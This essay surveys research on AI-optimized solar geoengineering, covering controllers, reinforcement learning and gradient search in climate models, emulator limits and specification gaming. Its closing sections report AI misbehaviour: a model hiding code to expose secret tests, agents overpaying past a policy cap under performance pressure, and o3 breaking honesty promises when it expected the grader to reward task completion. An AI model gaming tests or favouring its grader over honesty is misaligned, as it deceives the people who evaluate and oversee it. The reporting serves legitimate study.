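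Most of the other improvements were too small to trust. To test their method's accuracy, Brody and colleagues used it to predict the results of Kravitz's strategy, which they had also simulated in full. The prediction was too optimistic, and the error was about half the size of the apparent gap between that strategy and the best plan for temperature. The optimizer's curse could therefore account for some of the predicted gains.

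Natural variation caused a similar problem. When the researchers repeated the search with each of three simulations that differed only in their weather, the best plans changed. In a real deployment, there would be only one Earth to observe, and cooling would probably take decades to reach 1°C, if it ever did. Until then, it might be impossible to tell an optimized plan from an ordinary one.

The optimizer had favored injecting at the equator, but the results were almost as good without it, and the plans needed about 3 million tons less sulfur dioxide a year. *J* had no term for the amount of sulfur, so nothing kept the optimizer from using the extra tons for a benefit too small to detect.

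More injection sites allowed more targets. Brody and colleagues found a plan that nearly held five things steady at once: the three temperature measures, the position of the tropical rain belt and the extent of Arctic sea ice in September. But they could not add average global rainfall. A planner can choose only a few independent injection rates, far fewer than the number of climate features people care about.

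### Do the models agree?

A strategy that is best in one model may be a poor choice in another. Brody, MacMartin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM*, repeated the search in an American and a British climate model. The best strategy injected aerosols mainly at lower latitudes in the American model and mainly at high latitudes in the British one. Most of the disagreement came from differences in where the models warm under greenhouse gases, rather than in how they respond to aerosols. Better knowledge of aerosols alone would therefore not settle which strategy is best.

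A controller can distribute sulfur differently even in two versions of the same model. In Kravitz's simulation, the controller injected most of the sulfur at 30°N and 30°S. In the newer version of the model that Brody and colleagues used in 2025, a controller with the same three measures injected 52 percent at 15°S and only 4 percent at 30°N. The two studies also used different emissions scenarios, which may explain part of the difference.

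The 2026 study did find that injection at 15 and 60 degrees in both hemispheres worked reasonably well in both models. A planner that doesn't know which model is right might sensibly prefer this compromise to either model's optimum.

Rainfall is harder to predict than temperature. Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of UKESM1 and CESM2 Simulations*, report that injecting sulfur reduced warming in both models, but that changes in rainfall patterns are uncertain even without it. In a newer experiment that limits warming to about 1.5°C, Lee, Visioni and colleagues (2026) found that models differed in how much warming had to be offset, and therefore in how much sulfur was needed.

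Models' estimates can also agree by chance. Reflective's *Supplementary methods* calculates the cooling per million tons by multiplying two factors. Across four models, optical depth per million tons ranges from 0.008 to 0.014, and cooling per unit of optical depth ranges from 8.0 to 12.9°C. The models that are high on one factor happen to be low on the other, so their estimates of cooling per ton are fairly close. Reflective sees little physical reason for this pattern. If the real climate were low on both factors, a million tons would cool it by about 0.06°C, and if it were high on both, by about 0.18°C.

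A feedback controller could compensate for this error by injecting more or less, but a government that had budgeted for one amount might need nearly three times as much. More models would help show how wide the uncertainty is. Reflective's *Expand GeoMIP* counts only seven full climate models in the main project that compares geoengineering simulations, whereas the standard comparison of climate models includes more than 100.

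### Termination shock

Aerosols hide warming without removing the gases that cause it. If the injections stopped suddenly, the haze would clear within a few years and the hidden warming would return much faster than it had built up, an effect called termination shock.

By the end of Kravitz's simulation, the aerosols are offsetting about 4.8°C of warming that would otherwise have built up over eight decades. If the injections stopped, the oceans would delay part of the rebound. But if half of the 4.8°C came in the first ten years, the world would warm by 0.24°C a year, four times as fast as in the same scenario without geoengineering, and farmers, cities and wildlife would have far less time to adapt.

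The temperature score does not reflect this danger. *T*₀ stays within a fraction of a degree of its target throughout, so the last year scores about as well as the first, although a sudden stop would do much more damage then. An objective function would need a term for the amount of hidden warming, or a constraint on it, to account for the danger.

The size of the shock depends on how much warming the aerosols offset. Stopping a program that offsets half a degree cannot cause more than half a degree of warming, and a government could end it safely by reducing the injections over decades. A short interruption would also do little harm, because the existing haze would last long enough for spare aircraft to take over. The danger is a long interruption of a large program. A war or economic collapse severe enough to ground the aircraft might also prevent anyone from replacing them.

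### The free-driver problem

Free-riding leads countries to do too little about emissions. Solar geoengineering could be cheap enough to cause the opposite problem, in which whoever wants the most cooling can impose it on everyone else. The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman called this the free-driver problem. Smith and Wagner describe governments' task as cooperating "to restrain rather than increase action".

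Suppose three countries want 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5°C of cooling. Any of them can add aerosols and none can remove them. If the first two stop at the levels they want, the third keeps adding aerosols until cooling reaches 1.5°C. If each country's harm is the square of the difference between the actual cooling and the cooling it wants, the total harm is 1² + 0.5² + 0² = 1.25. A compromise at 1.0°C would reduce the total to 0.5, but the third country would be worse off and would have no reason to accept it without payment or pressure.

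In practice, few countries could act this way. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) consider a program to cool the world by 1°C by mid-century, which would need at least a hundred specialized aircraft. They think only ten states could manage this, and only the United States and China could continue against strong opposition. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* estimates that such a fleet would take many years to develop and cost tens of billions of dollars a year to build and run. Almost no private individual could afford such a fleet, and it would be hard to hide.

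These findings narrow the free-driver problem, but one of the few capable states, or a coalition that includes one, could still set the level for everybody. Smaller programs face lower barriers. SRM360 notes that planes could release aerosols at lower altitudes near the poles, so operators could modify existing aircraft. A country that did this only in the north could still affect people far away. In the model that Brody and colleagues used in 2025, injection at 60°N alone moves the tropical rain belt about three degrees of latitude south for each degree of global cooling.

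Other countries might respond to unilateral deployment by trying to warm the planet again. *It's Not the Climate, Stupid* describes research suggesting that this ability would make such deployment less likely but risk "dangerous brinkmanship". It also argues that a globally coordinated program designed to minimize climate harm is unlikely, given current geopolitics. Nearly all the simulations above assume such a program, with one controller and agreed targets that no government tries to change.

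### Research and the pressure to cut emissions

Supporters of research argue that governments may one day face a choice between dangerous warming and a technology they barely understand. Connolly notes that current pledges are probably too weak to keep warming below 2°C. If a government might deploy aerosols anyway, its neighbours would want to know beforehand how their rainfall could change. Simulations, which release no sulfur, have already revealed problems with simple plans, such as the tropical overcooling caused by a uniform haze.

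Research can also make a plan look safer than it is. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* calls for more modelling of regional effects but warns that relying too heavily on models can create false confidence. A chart of a controller meeting all its targets can easily create such confidence, because it leaves out effects that had no target. The same caution applies to strategies that AI systems learn in simulation.

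An older worry is that the prospect of cheap cooling will weaken efforts to cut emissions. The climate scientist Jessica Wan said in *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026) that geoengineering had long been "pretty taboo" for this reason. Ban-Weiss and Caldeira also warned that belief in a technical fix could raise emissions. The evidence is limited. *It's Not the Climate, Stupid* cites a handful of game-theory studies in which the prospect of geoengineering might help countries reach a climate agreement, though possibly with smaller emissions cuts. These results depend heavily on the modeller's assumptions about what governments want.

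None of the controller simulations can test this worry, because they fix emissions in advance. In Kravitz's model, the amount of carbon dioxide is the same whether the cooling succeeds or fails. In reality, a government that saw temperatures holding steady might delay closing its coal plants. The controller would then inject more sulfur and keep meeting its temperature target, while the oceans became more acidic and the warming hidden by the sulfur grew.

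## Reinforcement learning and gradient-based design of solar geoengineering

Kravitz's controller follows a short, hand-designed formula, and each extra target makes such a formula harder to design. AI methods could let a planner work with whole maps of temperature and rainfall instead of three averages. Researchers have tried this in simulation with reinforcement learning and with gradient search.

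### The 2019 proposal

In *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, Christian Schroeder de Witt and Thomas Hornigold worried that a crude aerosol program could disrupt the Indian monsoon, and proposed using reinforcement learning to train a planner with finer control. Each year, the planner would choose one of ten amounts of aerosol for each of 73 latitude bands, which gives 10⁷³ possible combinations. Their climate model, HadCM3, took about 15 hours to simulate one year on an ordinary processor, so a single ten-year training run would have taken about six days. They therefore suggested training the planner in an emulator that could run in milliseconds, then checking its strategies in HadCM3 or other full models.

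Their suggested reward depends only on the worst-affected place:

reward = −max (α₁ × |rainfall change| + α₂ × |temperature change|)

Here max takes the value from the worst of the model's 7,008 grid squares, and α₁ and α₂ are the weights on each kind of change. Suppose one plan leaves nine regions 0.2°C from their targets and a tenth 2°C away, while another leaves all ten 0.5°C away. The first plan has the smaller average error (0.38°C), but the second scores better on the worst-place reward. However, the most extreme of 7,008 squares in any year may simply have had an unusual season, so the planner could be responding to random weather.

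The proposal reported no trained strategy. A follow-up conference abstract, *Utilizing AI emulators to Model Stratospheric Aerosol Injections* (Agrawal and Schroder de Witt, 2023), describes a plan to alternate between training the planner and updating the emulator, so that the emulator could learn from the unfamiliar aerosol patterns the planner tries. It gives no results either.

### Trial and error inside a climate model

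In *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025) trained their system directly in a climate model rather than in an emulator. They used CAM3, an older model that runs quickly on a coarse grid, with a simplified ocean that stores heat but has no currents. In the simulation, carbon dioxide doubles instantly, to the same level as in Ban-Weiss and Caldeira's study. Without aerosols, the model warms by 2.67°C in 30 years.

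Every simulated month, a neural network receives maps showing how far temperature and the water balance (precipitation minus evaporation) are from their present-day values. It then sets the aerosol concentration in seven latitude bands. The network starts with random outputs, and the training algorithm adjusts it each month to favor patterns that raised the reward. After 30 years, or 360 decisions, the researchers reset the climate to the same starting point and begin another episode.

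The reward for each month is

*r* = −√(*a*² + *b*²)

where *a* is the temperature error and *b* is the water error, each as a fraction of the error that doubled carbon dioxide causes without aerosols. To find an error, the researchers average the climate around each circle of latitude and over five years, then take the size of its difference from the present-day value. They average these differences over all latitudes, giving each its share of the Earth's surface. A perfect month scores 0, and a month as bad as unmanaged warming scores about −1.41. The total score is the sum over all 360 months, with no discounting.

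The researchers set three tasks, each with its own training.

| Task | When aerosols start | What the reward counts | Average concentration learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilize the climate | As carbon dioxide doubles | Temperature and water, everywhere | Steady, about 30 mg per square meter |
| Reverse warming | About 5 years later, after 1.5°C of further warming | Temperature and water, everywhere | Almost 45 mg, falling to about 30 within 10 years |
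| Reverse tropical warming | About 5 years later, after 1.5°C of further warming | Temperature only, within 30° of the equator | Also high at first, but lower overall |

In the first task, the network's score rose from −400 to −99 after 34 episodes, or 1,020 simulated years, and did not improve with more training. The best plan that kept the aerosol concentration the same everywhere and at all times scored −124. These scores average about −0.28 and −0.34 a month. If temperature and water contributed equally, each error averaged about 19 percent of its unmanaged size under the trained network and 24 percent under the uniform plan.

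The network did better than constant aerosol on both temperature and water, whereas Ban-Weiss and Caldeira had found that adding more aerosol toward the poles improved the temperature results but worsened the water results. The network put more aerosol near the equator and at high latitudes. This makes physical sense, because high-latitude aerosol offsets the extra polar warming and tropical aerosol acts where the water balance changes most.

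But constant aerosol is a weak baseline. Quan and colleagues did not compare their network with the linear controllers that most researchers use, so they have not shown that reinforcement learning is better than existing methods. They also tested each network on the same emissions scenario it had trained on. A real-world controller would need to cope with emissions it had not trained on.

### A score better than the natural climate's

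The present-day climate varies naturally from year to year. The reward measures distance from that climate's long-term average, so it penalizes natural variation along with damage from warming or aerosols. A planner could therefore raise its score by damping the natural variation.

Quan and colleagues foresaw this and used five-year averages in the reward, because most short fluctuations cancel out over five years. They found no large change in variability. In the first task, however, the trained network scored slightly better than the undisturbed present-day climate would have, which they take as a sign that it slightly suppressed natural variation. The gap is small and could partly be chance. They don't report a version without the averaging, so it is unclear how much suppression the averaging prevented.

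The averaging also hides some harm. If one year is 1 mm a day too dry and the next is 1 mm a day too wet, the two cancel out in the five-year average, though farmers would suffer in both. Cold summers can cancel out warm winters, as in Kravitz's simulation, and a drier place can cancel out a wetter one at the same latitude, as in Ban-Weiss and Caldeira's study. Quan and colleagues closed one loophole in the reward but made it less sensitive to short droughts and floods.

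The network also left the poles too warm and the tropics too cool. Quan and colleagues suggest that the reward may have favored this pattern, because it depends on the size of an error but not its sign. Area weighting may also have contributed. The regions beyond 60° north and south cover about 13 percent of the Earth, so an error of 2°C there counts the same as an error of about 0.3°C everywhere else.

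### Why the network dosed heavily at first

In the task of reversing warming, the network began with about 23 million tons of aerosol above the Earth, about 50% more than the roughly 15 million eventually needed. The reason is thermal inertia, the ocean's slowness to warm or cool.

Suppose the world is 1.5°C too warm, and aerosols that exactly balance the carbon dioxide would remove 63 percent of the remaining excess every five years. The world would be 0.55°C too warm after five years and 0.20°C after ten. Suppose instead that operators add enough extra aerosol to eventually cool the world to 1°C below the target if they sustained it. The world reaches the target after about 4.6 years, and they can then cut back to the balancing amount. The excess warming, added up over time, is 7.5 degree-years under the steady plan and 2.9 under the early surge.

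A reward that sums errors over time will favor the surge unless it also penalizes rapid change. Quan and colleagues' reward had no term for the speed of cooling, the amount of aerosol or the danger of acting before anyone understands the side effects. The only direct limit was a cap on aerosol concentration, which they included because particles in a denser haze grow larger and reflect less light per ton.

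The network received no information about thermal inertia, so it must have learned the effect from experience. Studies in 2024 had found the same advantage in an early surge without reinforcement learning, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of the training. Quan and colleagues warn that a program meant to reverse a climate emergency would have an incentive to start with very large releases, just when operators would most need to go slowly and test the technology.

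### What the tropics-only reward ignores

The third task's reward includes temperature only within 30° of the equator. This leaves out half of the Earth's surface, including the poles, where warming is greatest. The reward also leaves out rainfall, so it would not have penalized a plan that cooled tropical countries by moving their monsoons.

Quan and colleagues chose this task to represent a program that protects people from dangerous tropical heat. A five-year average around a circle of latitude is a rough proxy even for that danger, which comes from particular hot, humid days in places where people live. The network beat constant aerosol on this narrow measure but still scored much worse than natural variation alone would have, so a better optimizer could probably have found a higher-scoring plan. The reward does not measure how that plan would affect rainfall.

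### Gradient search, eight days at a time

Dubey and colleagues used JAX-GCM, a differentiable atmospheric model of intermediate complexity (Davenport, Madan and colleagues, 2026, *JCM v1.1*). They warmed the sea surface by 4°C everywhere, which warmed the land by about 3.8°C. The optimizer then set how much to cool the sea surface in five bands, centered on the equator and on 20° and 45° latitude in each hemisphere. The simulation doesn't include aerosols or brighter clouds, so this cooling stands in for what they might achieve.

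The optimizer minimizes the loss

*L* = α*m*² + β*v* + μ*p* + λ*q*

- *m* is the difference between average land temperature and its target.
- *v* is the variance of the temperature error across the land, which measures how unevenly the error is spread.
- *p* is the average squared cooling in the five bands, and its weight μ of 0.01 discourages very strong cooling.
- *q* is the average squared change in cooling since the previous period, and its weight λ of 0.1 discourages sudden jumps.

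The researchers compared two objectives. The land-mean objective sets α to 1 and β to 0, so only the average temperature of the land matters. The pattern objective sets α to 1 and β to 0.5. If half the land is 2°C too warm and the other half 2°C too cold, then *m* is 0 and *v* is 4. The temperature terms then add 0 to the land-mean loss, just as they would if no land were too warm or too cold, but they add 2 to the pattern loss.

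For each eight-day segment, the optimizer adjusts the five amounts of cooling 15 times before applying them. Average land temperature approached its target within about ten weeks, and the optimizer held it there for the rest of the two-year run.

The segments have to be short because the atmosphere is chaotic. In the middle latitudes, a tiny change in today's weather grows by a factor of about 2.7 each week, so after four weeks it is about 55 times larger. A gradient calculated through four weeks of weather therefore mostly describes how one particular sequence of storms would have shifted, while the effect of cooling on the average climate has not grown. Metz, Freeman and Schoenholz (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, describe the same failure in systems as different as neural networks and physics simulations, so a more accurate climate model would not fix it.

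At 28 days, the calculated gradient typically pointed more than 40 degrees away from the direction that Dubey and colleagues found by rerunning the model with small changes. In the worst case it was 86 degrees off, which made it almost useless as a guide. Even so, runs with 30-day segments still removed 95 percent of the land warming, but a run with 50-day segments removed only 46 percent.

Short segments also prevent the optimizer from accounting for effects that come after the segment ends. This did little harm in JAX-GCM, because the researchers set the sea temperature directly and the air responds within weeks. With aerosols and a realistic ocean, most of the benefit would arrive years later. In the earlier thermal inertia example, extra aerosol that would eventually cool the world by 1°C cools it by about 0.004°C in the first eight days. An optimizer that counts only those eight days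 might add almost no aerosol or an enormous amount, depending on the weight μ. Quan's network could learn to allow for the delay because its reward covered 30 years, but it needed a thousand simulated years of trial and error.

### Two objectives, one average temperature

The two objectives did almost equally well on average land temperature. The local errors in the table are root-mean-square errors over land, as a share of the error without any intervention.

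| Result | Land-mean objective | Pattern objective |
|---|---|---|
| Land warming removed | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| Local temperature error remaining | 29% | 19% |
| Cooling of the equatorial band | 4.4°C | 3.2°C |
| Cooling of the band at 45°N | 3.7°C | 5.4°C |
| Rain near the equator | Too little | Close to target |

The land-mean optimizer concentrated its cooling at the equator, probably because that band contains the most ocean and so has the largest effect on the average. But strong cooling there suppresses the rising air that produces rain in the tropical rain belt above. The plan turned the warmed climate's excess of equatorial rain into a shortage of similar size.

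The pattern optimizer spread its cooling more evenly than the land-mean optimizer did. It nearly restored rainfall, evaporation and humidity at each latitude, though none of them was in its objective. Without these three outcomes in the comparison, the land-mean plan would have looked slightly better. The pattern optimizer requested about 10 percent more cooling, and its plan delivered about 16 percent more after accounting for how much ocean each band contains.

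Restoring the average rainfall at each latitude still left about a third of the rainfall error on individual patches of land.

The land-mean plan also left more local temperature error than a uniform plan that hardly needed an optimizer. Cooling all five bands by a constant 3.72°C, which takes the same effort as the pattern plan, left 22 percent of the error, compared with 29 percent for the land-mean plan. The comparison is not exact, because the uniform plan used somewhat more cooling than the land-mean plan.

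The pattern plan's advantage came from where it cooled rather than when. Holding each band at its average cooling for the whole run worked just as well as adjusting it every eight days. Anyone adopting the plan could therefore use five fixed cooling levels and would not need an AI system to keep changing them.

The experiment is good evidence that an average can hide damage, because the model, the warming and the cooling bands were the same under both objectives. It is much weaker evidence that a planner can safely leave rainfall out of its objective. Warmer seas caused all the warming in this simulation and the plan worked by cooling them, so cooling the whole ocean by 4°C would have fully restored the original climate, including rainfall. Aerosols cannot do this, because dimming sunlight enough to restore the temperature leaves the world drier. Dubey and colleagues cite an aerosol study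 in which three temperature targets did not restore rainfall until the researchers added rainfall as a target.

Even with the pattern objective, good results depended on having enough bands. With only three, the optimizer removed about three quarters of the land warming but did not improve rainfall over land. With seven, the temperature pattern improved much further, but rainfall hardly did. Splitting the five bands into 30 patches made the results worse, perhaps because the search settled on a poor solution.

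### Replaying the plan in two AI models

A plan that works in one model may work only because of that model's errors. Dubey and colleagues therefore replayed the pattern plan, unchanged, in two AI models. LUCIE is a pure emulator trained on weather records. NeuralGCM calculates large-scale air movements with physical equations and uses neural networks for smaller processes. The table shows how much of the local error remained over land after a one-year replay, with 100 percent meaning no improvement. The flat plan here cools every band by 4°C.

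| Model | Temperature, learned plan | Temperature, flat plan | Rain, learned plan | Rain, flat plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAX-GCM | 20% | 24% | 37% | 44% |
| NeuralGCM | 21% | 31% | 71% | 95% |
| LUCIE | 66% | 112% | 75% | 100% |

The learned plan beat the flat plan in every comparison. The optimizer's curse gives reason to suspect that the plan was exploiting errors in JAX-GCM, but an advantage that came only from those errors should have disappeared in the other models. The improvement was much smaller in both AI models, however, where more than 70 percent of the rainfall error remained, about twice the share in JAX-GCM.

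The two AI models differ in how useful they are as checks. NeuralGCM shares its equations for air movement with JAX-GCM, so the two could be wrong in the same way. LUCIE is more independent but less believable here, because its land warms by only 1.8°C when the oceans warm by 4°C. That is about half the land warming in the other two models, and physics-based models consistently show land warming faster than the sea.

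The researchers also used each AI model to design a plan. With the pattern objective, NeuralGCM's plan cooled most at 45°N, as JAX-GCM's had, while LUCIE's cooled least there and most in the subtropics. A planner trained only in LUCIE would therefore have recommended a very different plan, one that removed 82 percent of the land warming in LUCIE's simulation. With the land-mean objective, the plans from all three models concentrated the cooling at the equator. This suggests that the objective, rather than a fault in one model, causes this concentration, though Dubey and colleagues report the resulting drought only for JAX-GCM.

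LUCIE's trouble with warmer oceans is common among emulators, as Gavin's review noted. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models trained on historical weather. The models reproduced the recent climate about as well as a conventional model, but with oceans 2 or 4°C warmer, three of the eight predicted that land would cool. A planner trained to cool the land in one of those three emulators could therefore learn to warm the ocean.

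Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, tested three AI models with oceans 2°C warmer and found a similar mixture of strengths and weaknesses. All three increased global rainfall by about the right amount. As the ocean warmed, cBottle absorbed more energy from the sun than it lost, which would mean runaway warming if the ocean could respond. NeuralGCM got the land warming right but made errors in the tropical circulation, which matters to a planner trying to protect the rain belt. NeuralGCM could also become unstable, depending partly on the type of computer chip.

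Training emulators on simulations of many different climates can help. Zhang and Merlis note that the emulator ACE2 warms the land properly after training on a physics-based model's simulations, though not after training on weather records. But an emulator trained on a model's simulations inherits that model's errors. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) points out that matching new simulations from a reference model shows that an emulator is faithful to that model, not to the Earth.

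Beucler and colleagues also argue that greenhouse gases, aerosols and other influences must be explicit inputs that researchers can vary separately. Dubey's replay could not test this, because it gave every model a cooler sea but no aerosols. Building suitable emulators has only begun. *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (2025) presents the first machine learning dataset to include simulations of aerosol injection. The researchers had to add the aerosols' optical depth as an input, because the four standard inputs did not reflect the aerosols' effect on sunlight. *LUCIE-3D* (2025) describes a newer version of LUCIE that responds sensibly to rising carbon dioxide but does not fully reproduce natural changes in the stratosphere, where the aerosols would go.

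The replay therefore shows that, in three related or imperfect models, cooling the sea in this pattern works better than cooling it evenly. It can't establish whether aircraft could create the pattern or whether the real climate would respond the same way.

### What the simulations leave out

Both research teams present their work as a demonstration of a method. The table lists the main simplifications.

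| Feature | Quan and colleagues | Dubey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of warming | Carbon dioxide doubles overnight | Sea surface becomes 4°C warmer overnight |
| What the planner controls | Aerosol concentration in seven bands | Sea surface temperature in five bands |
| Aerosols | Stay where the planner puts them, at a fixed size | None |
| Ocean | Stores heat but has no currents | Temperature set by the researchers |
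| Length of each run | 30 years | Two or three years |

Winds would make neighboring bands hard to control separately, so some of the patterns that Quan's network learned may be impossible to produce in practice. The network also placed its aerosols in a model layer about 40 kilometers up, roughly twice as high as aircraft would fly.

Neither objective includes ozone or ocean acidity. Neither includes termination shock, even though Quan's simulation offsets more than 2.5°C of warming by the end. Dubey's runs are too short to include the slow response of ice sheets or deep water, and neither study lets governments change their emissions in response to the cooling.

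A neural network is also harder to inspect than the linear formula it might replace. An engineer can read the formula's gains and predict how it will react to an unusually warm year. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that a trained network may be hard to understand and that nothing guarantees it will stay stable. But when they first tested their algorithm in 21 versions of a much simpler climate model, where they could calculate the right answer, it remained stable and found that answer each time.

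A more realistic test should be computationally feasible. Quan and colleagues estimate that training in a modern climate model with a full ocean would require about 3,000 simulated years, which would take at most about two months to run on 2,000 processors.

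## Do past failures tell us about AI planners? The argument and its objections

No AI planner has yet run a large climate program, so there is no record of how such planners fail. People who worry about them argue partly from schemes that humans have run. Their argument has four premises:

1. Climate goals include more than any metric measures.
2. Optimizing a metric exploits the gap between the metric and the goal.
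3. AI systems search harder and faster than people.
4. The climate responds slowly, and some harm to it is irreversible.

The conclusion is that an AI planner with a narrow objective would be more dangerous than past schemes with equally narrow ones.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 apply just as well to a ministry or a carbon market, so the word "more" in the conclusion depends almost entirely on premise 3. The argument also has an unstated premise, that somebody will carry out the plan, or let the AI system do so, before anyone notices its flaws.

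### Can a metric cover a climate goal?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is probably the best-known defender of the first premise. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people write down a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly when such a machine is used outside the laboratory.

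Russell allows an exception for machines that act within a scope small enough for people to write down everything relevant. Software that schedules repairs at a wind farm affects little besides output, cost and the crew's safety. A planner that controls how much sunlight reaches every country affects more than anyone could list, and it affects people who have not been born. Russell asks whether a machine should serve the preferences a person has in 2022 or the ones that person will have in 2035. The same question would arise for a climate planner over a century.

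Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's theorem, mentioned earlier, puts a number on the difficulty. To keep a very capable agent from causing catastrophe, a fixed objective must contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

(1 ÷ *p*) × [*v* log₂(*v* ÷ *b*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*) ÷ (1 − *b*))]

Here *v* is the lowest value that people would not call a catastrophe, and *b* is roughly the value that results when a capable agent optimizes an arbitrary objective. *p* is the agent's average chance of being able to bring about even the most attainable outcome. A small *p* raises the total because most safe outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to identify many alternatives.

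If *v* is 0.5, *b* is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. That is 0.3 megabytes, less than a typical phone photo. For an agent that maintains a grid's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem gives only a minimum, so 0.3 megabytes would not guarantee safety. But whether supplying enough information is "impractical" depends on *p* and *b*, which nobody has measured for a climate planner.

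### Does optimization find the gap?

In Russell's short version, the second premise is that a system optimizing only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values" (quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, 2024). Suppose a planner can cut net emissions by 0.1 ton a year for each hectare of wild grassland that farmers plant with energy crops, and its objective has no term for grassland. It will recommend planting all of a region's 2 million hectares. At $50 a ton, the gain is $5 a hectare each year, but the planner would recommend the same thing if the gain were 5 cents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes this as implicit indifference to what the objective leaves out.

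Russell's "often" is an important qualification, because an omitted outcome can improve along with the measured one. In Dubey's simulation, a plan that aimed only at the pattern of land temperature also brought rainfall at most latitudes close to its target. In JUSTICE, the compromise policy had the most equal emissions, although neither reward included equality. The danger is greatest when the omitted and measured outcomes compete, as grassland and energy crops do.

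### Does AI search harder than people?

There is little evidence yet that it does for climate plans. Quan's network only modestly outperformed a constant haze, and five fixed cooling levels worked as well as the plan that Dubey's optimizer kept adjusting.

Humans are also stronger competition for AI optimizers than the premise implies. Thousands of credit developers searched the same rules in parallel for years, and each knew things about a particular forest or factory that no outsider did, which made the market as a whole a powerful optimizer.

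AI systems look much more formidable when they search through software. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. In its interim submissions, the model hid code that exposed information about the secret tests it had to pass. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. A climate planner that works inside a simulator is also searching through software, so I don't expect the weak results from Quan's and Dubey's experiments to last.

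Greater capability also makes a bad objective more dangerous. Marklund and colleagues point out that an agent taking random actions on a grid's software would probably cause minor problems at worst, because even getting a change accepted takes competence.

### How slow is the feedback?

The fourth premise is clearly true of the oceans. Carbonate minerals on the seafloor dissolve and neutralize added acid, but this takes thousands of years, according to RealClimate (2005). Resilience quotes a scientific passage that calls ocean warming, acidification and oxygen loss "virtually irreversible on the human time scale". Other parts of a climate plan give much faster feedback. A grid operator sees a mistake within seconds, and a stratospheric haze clears within a few years.

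Slow feedback is most harmful when the action is quick. Suppose a harm becomes measurable ten years after a program starts. A program that grows by 4 percent of its final size each year will be 40 percent complete by then, while one that takes three years will have been finished for seven. AI can shorten the planning, but it can't do much to speed up building a fleet of aircraft. Premises 3 and 4 therefore reinforce each other most in programs that need little construction, such as buying credits, changing what farmers plant, or increasing the releases from an existing fleet.

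### Russell's ocean

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) contains a thought experiment about this kind of harm. People ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It invents a catalyst for a fast reaction between sea and air, which restores the water's acidity to normal but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate. In the 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, Russell added that the people had learned to be careful and had insisted on non-toxic by-products and no harm to fish, two conditions that the catalyst meets.

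In *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?*, Wells reports a related example from a radio interview. A climate control system has to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, and the easiest way is to get rid of humans. If its designers forbid killing, it persuades people to have fewer children.

The problem in both stories is a narrow objective rather than a model error. They also show that patching is unreliable, because each new constraint blocks only one bad plan.

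The details are less convincing. Losing a quarter of the oxygen would leave people at sea level with about as much as people in Bogotá breathe now. That would be a disaster, especially in the mountains, but most people would not suffocate. Getting rid of humans would also be a poor way to restore preindustrial carbon dioxide levels, because much of the gas already emitted would stay in the air for centuries.

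Russell can concede these details, since the thought experiment only needs some harmful side effect that nobody listed. Its assumptions matter more. In *If We Succeed*, Russell openly assumes that the machine is highly competent and that people cannot specify their preferences completely. The thought experiment also assumes that nobody stops the plan. A chemist who read the equation for a reaction that consumes oxygen would see oxygen among the reactants. The disaster therefore requires either a machine that can release the catalyst without human approval or a plan too complicated for the chemists to follow.

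### Do present AI systems game their measures?

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested AI agents in a simulated customer service department. Five agents with different roles, such as billing and support, deal with the same customer in turn. Each can pay compensation up to its own limit and must ask a finance reviewer to approve anything larger. Company policy also caps the customer's total compensation, and the agents can look up earlier payments before making new ones.

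The researchers ran the simulation 60 times, six times with each of ten language models. The total exceeded the cap in 47 runs (78 percent). The rate for individual models ranged from a third of runs to all of them. Under stronger pressure to perform, the agents paid more and checked the payment history less often.

Ma and colleagues call this "KPI gaming", after the key performance indicators that companies use to judge staff. The payments alone don't establish gaming, because each was within the limits of the agent that made it, and an agent that forgot to check the history would break the cap as easily as one that ignored it to improve its score. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* advises tracing a failure to specification, learning, execution or their interaction before blaming the objective. Here, interaction between the agents explains most of the failure, though the effect of pressure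 suggests that the performance measure also contributed.

The failure was also fixable. After an AI repair agent changed the workflow, none of 20 new runs with one model exceeded the cap, although an AI auditor reported other possible problems in nine of those runs.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied motive more directly. They wanted to know whether a model does what its developers want or what it expects its grader (the automated process that scores its work in training) to reward. The two usually coincide, so ordinary tests cannot tell them apart. The researchers therefore made them conflict:

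- They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
- They wrote a second set with the preferences reversed.
- They trained one copy of a model on each set, then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both saved during a reinforcement learning run that trained for capability and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise. Each figure is based on about 300 trials.

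| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

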